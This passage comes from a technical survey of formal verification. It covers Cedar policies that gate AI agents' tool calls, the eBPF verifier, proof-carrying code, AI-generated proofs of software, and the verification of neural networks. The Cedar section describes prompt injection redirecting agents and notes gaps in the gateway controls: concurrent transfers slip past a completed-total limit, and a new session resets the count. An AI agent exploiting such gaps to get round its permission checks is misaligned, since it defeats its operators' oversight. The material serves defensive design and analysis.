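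Groups inside other groups make the translation harder. If team A belongs to team B, then B cannot belong to A, but unless the translation includes this constraint, the solver may return an impossible example. A general rule that no team contains itself would have to quantify over all teams, which makes the problem undecidable. A policy can refer to only finitely many teams and users, so Cutler and colleagues have the compiler write out the rule separately for each of them, which is enough to make the analysis both sound and complete.

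They proved this on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) added computer-checked proofs for five analyses that AWS uses, although the proofs still assume the solver is correct. A demonstration tool built on this work found possible mistakes in the policies of three of eight example applications, and the solver took less than 40 milliseconds per question.

Cutler and colleagues tested Cedar on three example applications. It decided requests 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego and 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA, another rival, though OpenFGA's developers had not optimised the in-memory storage used in the test. Checking whether a rewritten policy set was equivalent to the original took 75 milliseconds on average. The restrictions had little effect on what the team could express. They reproduced all three applications with one simplification: a code repository could have only one owner, which had to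 be an organisation.

Much of Doyle and Patil's criticism does not apply to Cedar because it is not a general-purpose language. It is for writing permission rules, which are a narrow subject, and most of the rules people want are short.

#### Limiting the tool calls of AI agents

AWS made Cedar policies generally available for AI agents in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An agent built on a language model acts by calling tools, such as one that issues refunds. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against the policies and blocks anything they don't permit. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the model is untrustworthy because hidden instructions in a web page or message can redirect it. Cedar limits only what the policies can express, so the model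 that chooses the actions can be arbitrarily expressive.

Analysis can catch mistakes that a careful reader would miss. In one of AWS's examples, a policy allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An administrator then changes the exception to cover only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new policy allows the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy blocked, even though the added condition looks like a tighter rule. The analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive, but the solver cannot determine whether the administrator intended that, which is a question about the specification.

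The policies also depend on correct inputs. In a similar example, the customer's status comes from a signed token that the model cannot alter, but the product types come from the model's own tool call. If the model leaves "limited edition" off the list, the policy permits the discount, and only a check inside the tool could catch the error.

Cedar's largest limitation for agents is that it evaluates each request separately. It cannot enforce a rule such as "no more than $5,000 in transfers per day", because that depends on earlier requests. Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's past actions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis does not work on policies that use these rules, and that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for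 this reason.

Without the analysis, errors in such rules are easier to miss. InfoQ describes a rule that limits completed transfers to a total of $5,000. An agent that starts three $2,000 transfers at once gets all three through, because none has finished when the gateway checks the others. A rule that counts requested transfers stops the third. Under either rule, starting a new session resets the count, because the history covers a single session and the caller supplies the session's identifier, as AWS's *Temporal policies* warns.

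There is also demand for such rules outside AWS. NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining agents. The reasons Raman (2026) gives in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* include decidable comparison of policies and a path to rules about sequences of actions.

### The eBPF verifier in Linux

eBPF, which is part of Linux, is a much older example of a restricted language that its users have pushed to expand. It lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for example to filter network traffic. An error there could crash or expose the whole machine, so a verifier must approve each program before it runs. The verifier follows every path through the program, one instruction at a time, and records what it infers about each value, such as whether it is a valid memory address.

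The verifier rejects many safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of three popular projects made to satisfy the verifier, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case. The most common change, made in 27 of the 72 cases, was to split or simplify a large program to stay within the verifier's limits. The developers of another system, BMC, had to split their code into seven programs. The study looked only at changes made because of verifier problems, so it doesn't show how often the verifier rejects programs.

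The verifier can reject a correct program because of how it was compiled. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of a program with two short functions that reads a number and adds one to it. If the programmer compiles it with optimisation off, the verifier loses track of a memory address and reports an invalid access. According to the Rex study, many eBPF programs pass only at one particular optimisation setting.

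Unreachable code causes other rejections. The verifier tracks each number both as a range and as a pattern of known bits. If the range allows only 5 but the known bits require an even number, no number fits both, so the program can never reach that point. The standard verifier can miss such contradictions and then reject the program for an error in code that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) proposes a check for them. With this check, the verifier accepted five safe programs that the standard version rejected. Its verdicts were unchanged on 5,563 other test cases, including all 1,514 programs in the kernel's own tests that it is supposed to reject.

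Kernel developers have repeatedly loosened the limits. At first a program could have at most 4,096 instructions and no loops. In 2019 Linux 5.2 raised the limit to one million for privileged users, and Linux 5.3 began to accept loops that the verifier can follow to their end. *SafeBPF* (2024) notes that unprivileged users still have the old size limit and that unbounded loops remain forbidden for everyone. In 2022 Linux 5.17 added a built-in function that repeats a piece of code up to about eight million times, so the verifier no longer has to follow each repetition separately.

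Each of these changes makes the verifier more complicated, and its guarantee depends on its code being correct. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it increasingly hard to keep correct. For example, a change in Linux 5.5 was meant to give the verifier more precise ranges for some 32-bit values, but an error in the change, now listed as CVE-2020-8835, made it compute incorrect ranges. An ordinary user could exploit this error to take full control of the machine.

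## Supplying a proof instead of limiting the language

The designers of Cedar and eBPF restricted their languages so that a verifier could reach a result without help. The main alternative is to allow any program and require its author to send a proof with it. The user's computer then only has to check the proof, not find it. Such a proof is a certificate, which is an object supplied with a system and checkable by a small trusted program.

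### Proof-carrying code

George Necula set out the method in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He and Peter Lee had already tried it on the problem eBPF addresses, running other people's programs safely in the kernel. The kernel is the code's "consumer" and the program's author is its "producer".

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy. It lists the rules a program must obey, such as which memory addresses it may write to, and the axioms and rules of inference that a proof may use.
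2. The producer writes the program in ordinary machine code and runs a tool called a verification condition generator on it. The tool goes through the code and outputs a logical formula which, if true, implies that the program obeys the policy. For each loop the producer must also supply an invariant, a statement that holds every time the loop starts again.
3. The producer proves the formula, by hand or with any software, and sends the code, the invariants and the proof.
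4. The consumer runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received, and checks that the proof is a valid proof of the resulting formula. If it is, the code can run at full speed with no further checks.

The consumer's safety depends on the policy, the generator and the checker, but not on the producer's honesty. If an attacker alters the code in transit, the formula changes and the old proof will normally no longer be valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy.

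For the pump, suppose the controller's last line is u = min(v, 4095 − x), where v is the result of an arbitrary program that analyzes past readings and estimates wear. No verifier can predict v for every such program, but the proof only has to show that x + min(v, 4095 − x) ≤ 4095. The proof is short because the engineer wrote the program with a proof in mind. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the second one, so the sum is at most x + (4095 − x) = 4095. The pump still needs a timer in case the program never outputs a command.

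*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) uses small network filters in hand-written machine code as its examples. Each proof needed checking only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters written for BPF, the ancestor of eBPF.

### Why checking is decidable when finding is not

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. The checker examines the statements one by one and stops at the end of the list, so it can always determine whether a text proves a formula, even in a logic where no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary formula is true.

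A program could search for a proof by generating every possible text, shortest first, and checking each. The search eventually finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise it never stops. The program can't calculate when it is safe to give up, because no computable function of a formula's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. If such a bound existed, the program could stop after checking every text up to that length, and provability would be decidable.

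Some safe programs have no proof of safety, but this matters less in practice than it might seem. A programmer who believes a program is safe usually has a reason, and a proof is that reason written out in full. For most programs, the main obstacle is the effort of writing the proof.

The checker must also be correct, and even a small checker can have bugs. *Keel* (2026) describes an eBPF proof checker that comes with its own proof of soundness. The paper tested Keel and the checker of a rival system, BCF, on about 64 million corrupted certificates. Keel never crashed or hung, while the test exposed five bugs in BCF's checker, including two that no other method had found.

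### What a proof used to cost

Proof assistants are programs in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a small core checks every step. Two widely used examples are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Their logics can express almost any mathematics, so proof assistants cannot find most proofs automatically. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* contrasts proof assistants with SMT solvers, whose restricted language makes them predictable enough for AWS to run a billion times a day.

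The standard example of how much work a proof takes is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and a proof that the code matches a specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines for each line of code. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues attribute about nine of those years to tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The other 11 person-years amount to 15 months of skilled work per thousand lines of code. For CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports eight lines of proof for each line of code.

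Restricted languages appeal largely because few organisations have the resources to supply such a proof, and most programs change too often for a proof that takes years.

AI agents have since sharply reduced the human work that proofs require. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs suit language models unusually well because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does no harm if the model makes things up. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines that its programmers had not designed for verification. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. That is ten times seL4's ratio, although the proof also covers several user programs and extends down to machine instructions. Long proofs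 are no longer a serious problem when no person has to write or read them. The researchers did have to plan the work, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the method to software already in use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

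All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see if they crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes an input to the library. The team converted these tests into specifications, and each resulting theorem covers every input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, far too many to test individually.

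Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that "no crash" here means that the program exits normally, without a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). For a program of 18,000 machine instructions, the proof is about 600,000 lines long, or 33 per instruction, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

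Trying to prove a program safe also exposes its bugs, because the proof can't be completed while they remain. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The guarantee is much narrower than correctness, since a library can return a wrong answer without crashing and still satisfy the theorem. It also excludes functions that no fuzz test reaches. The proofs apply to binaries for RISC-V, an open processor design, running on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. The same library compiled for an Intel laptop is a different binary and would need another proof. Because the zlib compression format has a published specification, Claude could prove something stronger about the Linux kernel's zlib code, namely that it matches that specification.

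The original seL4 proof was about C code and assumed the compiler was correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that a proof about the binary holds even if the compiler has bugs, and that the same machine model can be used for programs written in many languages.

### SP1 Hypercube

The main objection to all this work is that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. SP1 Hypercube is an example of how those steps can go wrong.

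SP1 is a zero-knowledge virtual machine. It runs a RISC-V program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, so others don't have to rerun it. SP1 records each instruction as a row of numbers, and each row must satisfy a set of equations for the proof to be accepted. If the equations accept an incorrect row, someone could "prove" a false result and, on a financial network, might use it to steal money. In October 2025, SP1's developer, Succinct Labs, and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify the machine's "entire core", covering 62 instructions, against the official RISC-V specification.

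*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports that SP1 failed the JALR test in the standard RISC-V test suite. Under the specification, the JALR instruction adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 left out the second step. If the sum is 1,001, for example, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 kept 1,001 and crashed because that address is not divisible by four.

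The Lean theorem about JALR is still true because it assumes that the sum is divisible by four before the missing step, which excludes every input that triggers the bug. According to a comment in the proof file, a newer version of SP1 would make this assumption provable. The project also aimed only to show that SP1 accepts no incorrect step, whereas the JALR bug made SP1 reject correct ones. The bug could have let an attacker halt the service, but not forge a result. Compilers almost never produce jumps that trigger it, and Succinct fixed it in its next release.

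Alex Hicks then used a language model to audit the other theorems and found worse problems.

- The theorem for one comparison instruction assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was true but proved nothing. A copying error had caused this, and the instruction itself was correct.
- Theorems for four instructions that load two or four bytes compared them with a specification for loading one byte.
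- Those four and two other load theorems relied on unfinished proofs, which Lean lets authors mark with the word "sorry".
- Three instructions had no theorem.

In Gunton's final count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. Lean's core made no errors in these cases. A reader could have found "sorry" with a text search, but finding the one-byte specification required comparing definitions with the RISC-V manual.

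### Replies to the objection

Much of SP1's trouble came from having dozens of separate theorems, each with its own assumptions. Gunton recommends a small number of theorems about the system as a whole. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof, the main theorem describes what appears on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The proof has to establish every intermediate assumption, so an assumption like the one about JALR would have had to appear in the main theorem, where a reader could see it. This is a strong reply for systems whose purpose can be stated briefly. A machine that never outputs anything would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran the system to confirm that it responds.

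Testing can catch some bad specifications. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions from the main Python interpreter into Lean, and tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. Such tests would probably have caught the one-byte loads in SP1, since one-byte and four-byte loads give different answers on most data.

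Tools can also compare a theorem with an agreed statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that when Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of the theorem, a tool confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main public library. This precaution is worth taking because, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem in the accompanying paper. But most software has no such statement to compare with.

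A tool can also generate the specification automatically. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes one that does this for translations from Rocq to Lean, where the specification is that the new code must match the old. This works well when people already trust the old code, but any mistakes in that code carry over to the translation.

None of these replies fully addresses errors in the models and software that a proof depends on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates the model into Lean. SP1's proofs had relied on both the model and its translation being correct. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that runs compiled Lean programs. The proof about zlib was valid, but it did not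 cover the runtime.

### What remains for restricted languages

When proofs take little work to produce, the difficulty of verifying ordinary code is no longer a reason for engineers to give up expressive power. The developers of xv6 and the 123 libraries wrote in general-purpose languages, and the proofs came afterwards. People also have much less to read than the full proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are 0.4 per cent of the total, but they would still fill a 500-page book, and an error in any of them could undermine the guarantee.

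In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that this kind of reading is becoming the weak point. Verified systems used to be rare, and expert reviewers studied each one closely. With AI, the number of verified systems has grown far faster than the number of people who can judge what their theorems mean. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead list the properties they have proved and the assumptions they have made.

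Restricted languages keep two advantages over supplying a proof. A decision procedure can show that a program is unsafe by giving a counterexample, while a missing proof may mean either that the program is unsafe or that nobody has found the proof yet. Comparing two versions of a Cedar policy also needs no separate specification, because the old version serves as the standard for the new one.

Restrictions on what a system can do may help even more, because they shorten the specification. To prove that a powerful pump with an elaborate controller is safe, someone must model the sensor, controller and pipe, and someone else must check that the model is accurate. If the pump is too weak to reach the pressure limit, an inspector only needs to read the rating on its label. Proof-writing agents, however cheap to run, do not make the longer specification easier to read. They also cannot help when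 nobody can write a specification, such as one for what makes a chatbot's advice harmful.

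## Verifying a trained neural network

Proofs about ordinary software usually build on the programmer's reasons for thinking the code is safe. A trained network provides no such reasons, because training adjusts its parameters in small steps until the outputs are good enough, and nobody decides what any single parameter is for. A verifier therefore has to work from the finished parameters alone.

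Verifying a trained network means checking whether every input that meets a condition P gives an output that meets a condition Q. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses Q as a single number that must stay above zero. Researchers most often check local robustness, which means that a photograph the network labels correctly keeps that label when each pixel changes by up to a small amount ε. The number that must stay above zero is then the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.

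### Two cases per unit

For networks of ReLUs, this question is decidable by the same split into cases used for the pump's one-ReLU rule. Each case specifies, for every unit, either that x ≥ 0 and the output is x, or that x < 0 and the output is 0. Within a case, the whole network is a linear function. If the property is also linear, "some input violates it" becomes a list of linear inequalities, and standard methods quickly determine whether the list has a solution. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ lists, so the procedure always halts, but with 300 units there could be about 2 × 10^90 lists to check.

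Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by turning any 3-SAT formula into a network. The condition "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)), which is 1 if any input is 1 and 0 if all are 0. "Not a" becomes 1 − a. The network adds the results for all n conditions, so it can output n only if some setting of the variables satisfies the formula. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

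This encoding needs only one layer of ReLUs, so making a network shallow does not remove the difficulty. However, the hardest cases are rare in practice. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them.

### A network with two units

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how verifiers avoid checking every case. Let

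f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x from −1 to 1,

and let the specification be f(x) ≤ 0.1. The output is obviously always 0. But the verifier has two separate units to deal with, and the simplest method treats them as unrelated.

That method, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1. This is sound because the true output is inside that range. But the range also includes values above 0.1, so the verifier has to return "don't know". The range is too wide because the method lets the first unit use x = 1 while the second uses x = −1, although both receive the same x.

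Linear bounds preserve part of the connection between the two units. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Subtracting the second unit's lower line from the first unit's upper line gives an upper bound on f:

(x + 1)/2 − αx.

With α = 0 or α = 1, this reaches 1 at one end of the range, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1/2, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1/2 everywhere, which is enough to prove f(x) ≤ 0.6 but not f(x) ≤ 0.1.

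Splitting into cases finishes the proof. If x ≥ 0, both units output x, and if x < 0, both output 0, so the difference is 0 in either case. Two units have four combinations of cases, but the other two are impossible because they require x to be both negative and non-negative.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers combine quickly computed bounds with splitting in a method called branch and bound. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the verifier first computes a bound for the whole problem and stops if that bound proves the property. Otherwise, it picks a ReLU, creates a subproblem for each of the ReLU's two cases, and computes a bound for each subproblem. It splits again wherever a bound is still too loose. The verifier has proved the property once the bounds prove it for every subproblem. If every unit in some subproblem has a fixed case and the property still fails, the verifier has found a real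 violation.

Most units never need splitting. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) describe a unit as stable if its input range does not cross zero, because only one of its cases is then possible. Unstable units make the verifier overestimate, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Fixing one unit's case narrows the ranges of others and can make them stable. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units settled the rest.

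α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, is a branch-and-bound verifier built on linear bounds. The α stands for slopes like the one in the example, which the tool tunes separately for each unstable unit. The β stands for a second set of numbers that it tunes to make use of the constraints from earlier splits, such as "this unit's input is at least zero". It processes many subproblems at once on a graphics processor, and adds further inequalities to rule out impossible combinations of cases.

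The number of subproblems is usually far below 2ⁿ. Ren and colleagues recorded search trees of roughly 160 to 2,500 subproblems when they ran α,β-CROWN on five image classifiers. The bound improved in at least 96.6 per cent of splits, so they could skip several splits ahead and turn back only if they had gone too far. This reduced the average running time by 17 to 30 per cent.

The competition also shows how much splitting contributes. An entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds with tuned slopes, but never splits. On the aircraft networks it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

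### How architecture sets the difficulty

Networks are easiest to verify when their inputs do not interact. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each input, and the model adds up their outputs. The worst-case total is the sum of the small networks' worst cases, so a verifier can check each input separately, as it could for the pump's linear rule. However, the model cannot represent, for example, a drug that is dangerous only in combination with another.

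In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied additive models that are modified to allow some interaction between inputs. They looked for the smallest set of inputs that, once fixed, guarantees the model's prediction whatever values the other inputs take, which is harder than plain verification. For an additive model, the number of verification queries grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. If each small network in the model can read even a small, fixed number of inputs together, the worst case becomes as hard as for an unrestricted network.

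They recover an efficient method by allowing an input shared by several small networks to take a different value in each. This causes the same overestimate as treating the two copies of ReLU(x) as unrelated. Any set of inputs that passes this stricter test guarantees the prediction, but the method may miss a smaller set that also guarantees it.

Smooth activation functions can contain exponentials, as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), does. Tarski's decision method for the real numbers covers addition and multiplication but not exponentiation, and he asked whether the real numbers remain decidable when exponentiation is added. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proved that verifying networks with a certain set of smooth functions is decidable if and only if the answer is yes. The question was open when the paper appeared, but Angus Macintyre and Alex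 Wilkie had shown in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials in number theory, is true.

An engineer can avoid this question by accepting a small error. Finding the highest and lowest output of a sigmoid network to within a given tolerance is NP-complete, the same complexity class as for ReLU networks.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, can be even harder to verify. A transformer encoder reads a whole text and accepts or rejects it. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2025), Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange asked whether a given encoder accepts any text. The question is undecidable for a commonly studied class of encoders with exact arithmetic and texts of any length. It becomes decidable when numbers have a fixed width, but some versions are still hard for NEXPTIME, a class that includes problems that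 provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

The practical obstacle to verifying a transformer is the number of possible inputs, not undecidability. Every real transformer uses fixed-width numbers, and most have a maximum text length, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens still allows 10^5,000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Two networks that compute exactly the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. One set of competition problems comes from a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to make more of its units unstable without changing its outputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of these problems, while SuperSimple solved 52.

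### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017 the ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers, were a serious challenge to verify. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. Reluplex lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input during the search for a solution, then repairs the inconsistency, and splits the problem into cases only if the same ReLU keeps needing repair. It answered each of eight simple test questions in at most 93 seconds, while the general-purpose solvers CVC4 and Z3 could not answer any of them within four hours each.

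The real properties took longer to check. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which a network gave wrong advice. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict, but it did neither. The lookup table gave different advice for that input, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

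By 2026 these networks were easy to verify. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, proved the threshold property for all 45 networks in under three seconds each, not counting start-up time. PyRAT and two other tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 186 aircraft problems in the competition.

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

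| What the network does | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a simulated drone stable | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Labels small photographs, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Recognises traffic signs, using mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
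| Labels photographs in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Labels photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters, the values set during training, is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, so few units become unstable, while the transformer problems allow every pixel to change by one step out of 255. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer problems and removed the ones that were easy to prove, so the tool's score of 123 out of 200 understates how well it would do on ordinary photographs. In all 36 traffic-sign problems that were solved, the answer was a counterexample, so no tool proved any of those networks robust.

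Most properties for image networks concern one photograph and images very similar to it, so a proof for one photograph implies nothing about the next. The drone and aircraft properties cover whole regions of possible situations, which is closer to what a safety case needs, but those networks have only a few inputs.

Verification can take too long even for local properties. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed another set of competition problems, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 local properties of networks trained to be easier to verify. It failed to finish 2,994 of them within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. The competition used 60 problems from this collection, sampled to favor the slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

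#### Errors in the verifiers

Like the eBPF verifier, neural network verifiers can have bugs that cause false approvals. One verifier, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, far more than α,β-CROWN. A false proof would be hard to detect on these problems because their proposers had removed nearly all the ones with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, so its perfect result is weak evidence.

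To catch such errors, the α,β-CROWN team contributed problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Their own tool received one penalty on this set, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight.

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no penalties. Avoiding penalties in one competition does not prove that its code is sound. In the long term, the organisers want to require a certificate for every "proved" verdict.

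### Rounding

A property proved for a neural network over the real numbers can fail when the network runs on a computer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single unit. It is easy to prove that the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases over the real numbers as x grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, the output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds the denominator up.

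In floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines that add numbers in different orders. The usual file format for exchanging networks does not record enough detail to determine which output a machine will produce.

A margin protects against small errors. In the two-unit example, the true output is 0 and the limit is 0.1, so rounding would have to contribute more than 0.1 to break the property. SoftSign's property has no margin, because two neighbouring inputs may have almost equal outputs. A verifier that relies on a margin still needs a proved bound on the network's total rounding error as it runs.

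The verifier's own arithmetic is a second source of error. Reluplex used floating-point numbers because exact fractions were at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recomputed its equations if the error exceeded one in a million, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when run on an ordinary processor.

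Rounding also makes it hard to tell which of two verifiers is right when they disagree. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment, and the counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if the output violates the property with no tolerance applied.

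The most direct solution is to verify the network's program code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such tasks, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of tasks and a wrong one on 3 per cent. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. At present, engineers verifying a network of useful size therefore have to use tools that mostly analyse an idealised version of it.

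### Language models

VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Kimi K2 is a transformer, and it is more than ten million times larger than the transformers in the competition. Their designers had reduced them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the best credible result was still only 61.5 per cent.

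Verification requires a property worth proving, which better verifiers alone would not provide. For photographs, it is reasonable to define "looks the same" as a small change to each pixel. Text has no equivalent, since adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Harmful output is equally difficult to specify, because whether an answer is harmful depends on facts outside the text. A developer could specify precisely that a model must never output a particular word, but a simple filter would ensure this without any proof about the model.

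The sentence classifiers in the competition show how far researchers have got with text. Their task is to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, because European law requires the chatbot to disclose that it is not. Ladner and colleagues describe how the proposers built the specifications:

1. Take a sentence and generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
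2. Use another network to turn each variant into a point described by 30 numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box around those points.
4. Ask whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Neither result translates directly into a statement about sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box, and perhaps no sentence corresponds to it. A proof covers only wordings whose points fall inside the box, and a user may choose one that the proposers never generated. The network that turns sentences into points is also outside the proof. The proposers suggest using such a classifier to screen the inputs of a larger model, in which case the guarantee would apply to the screening step and not to the larger model's answers.

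## Networks designed to be easy to verify

The tools in the verification competition have to work with networks that are already trained. An engineer can instead build or train a network so that a fast, crude check is enough to prove the property. This prevents the network from learning some functions it otherwise could, and usually makes it less accurate.

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to verify, as the rewritten networks in the competition showed. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the example of a function that is 1 for x below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and then stays at 0. A network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) or as ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)). For x from 0 to 2, interval bounds place the output of the first formula between −1 and 2, and the output of the second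 between 0 and 1, which is the exact range.

### Training on the worst case

Certified training searches for networks on which such bounds are tight. The basic method uses interval bounds and repeats five steps:

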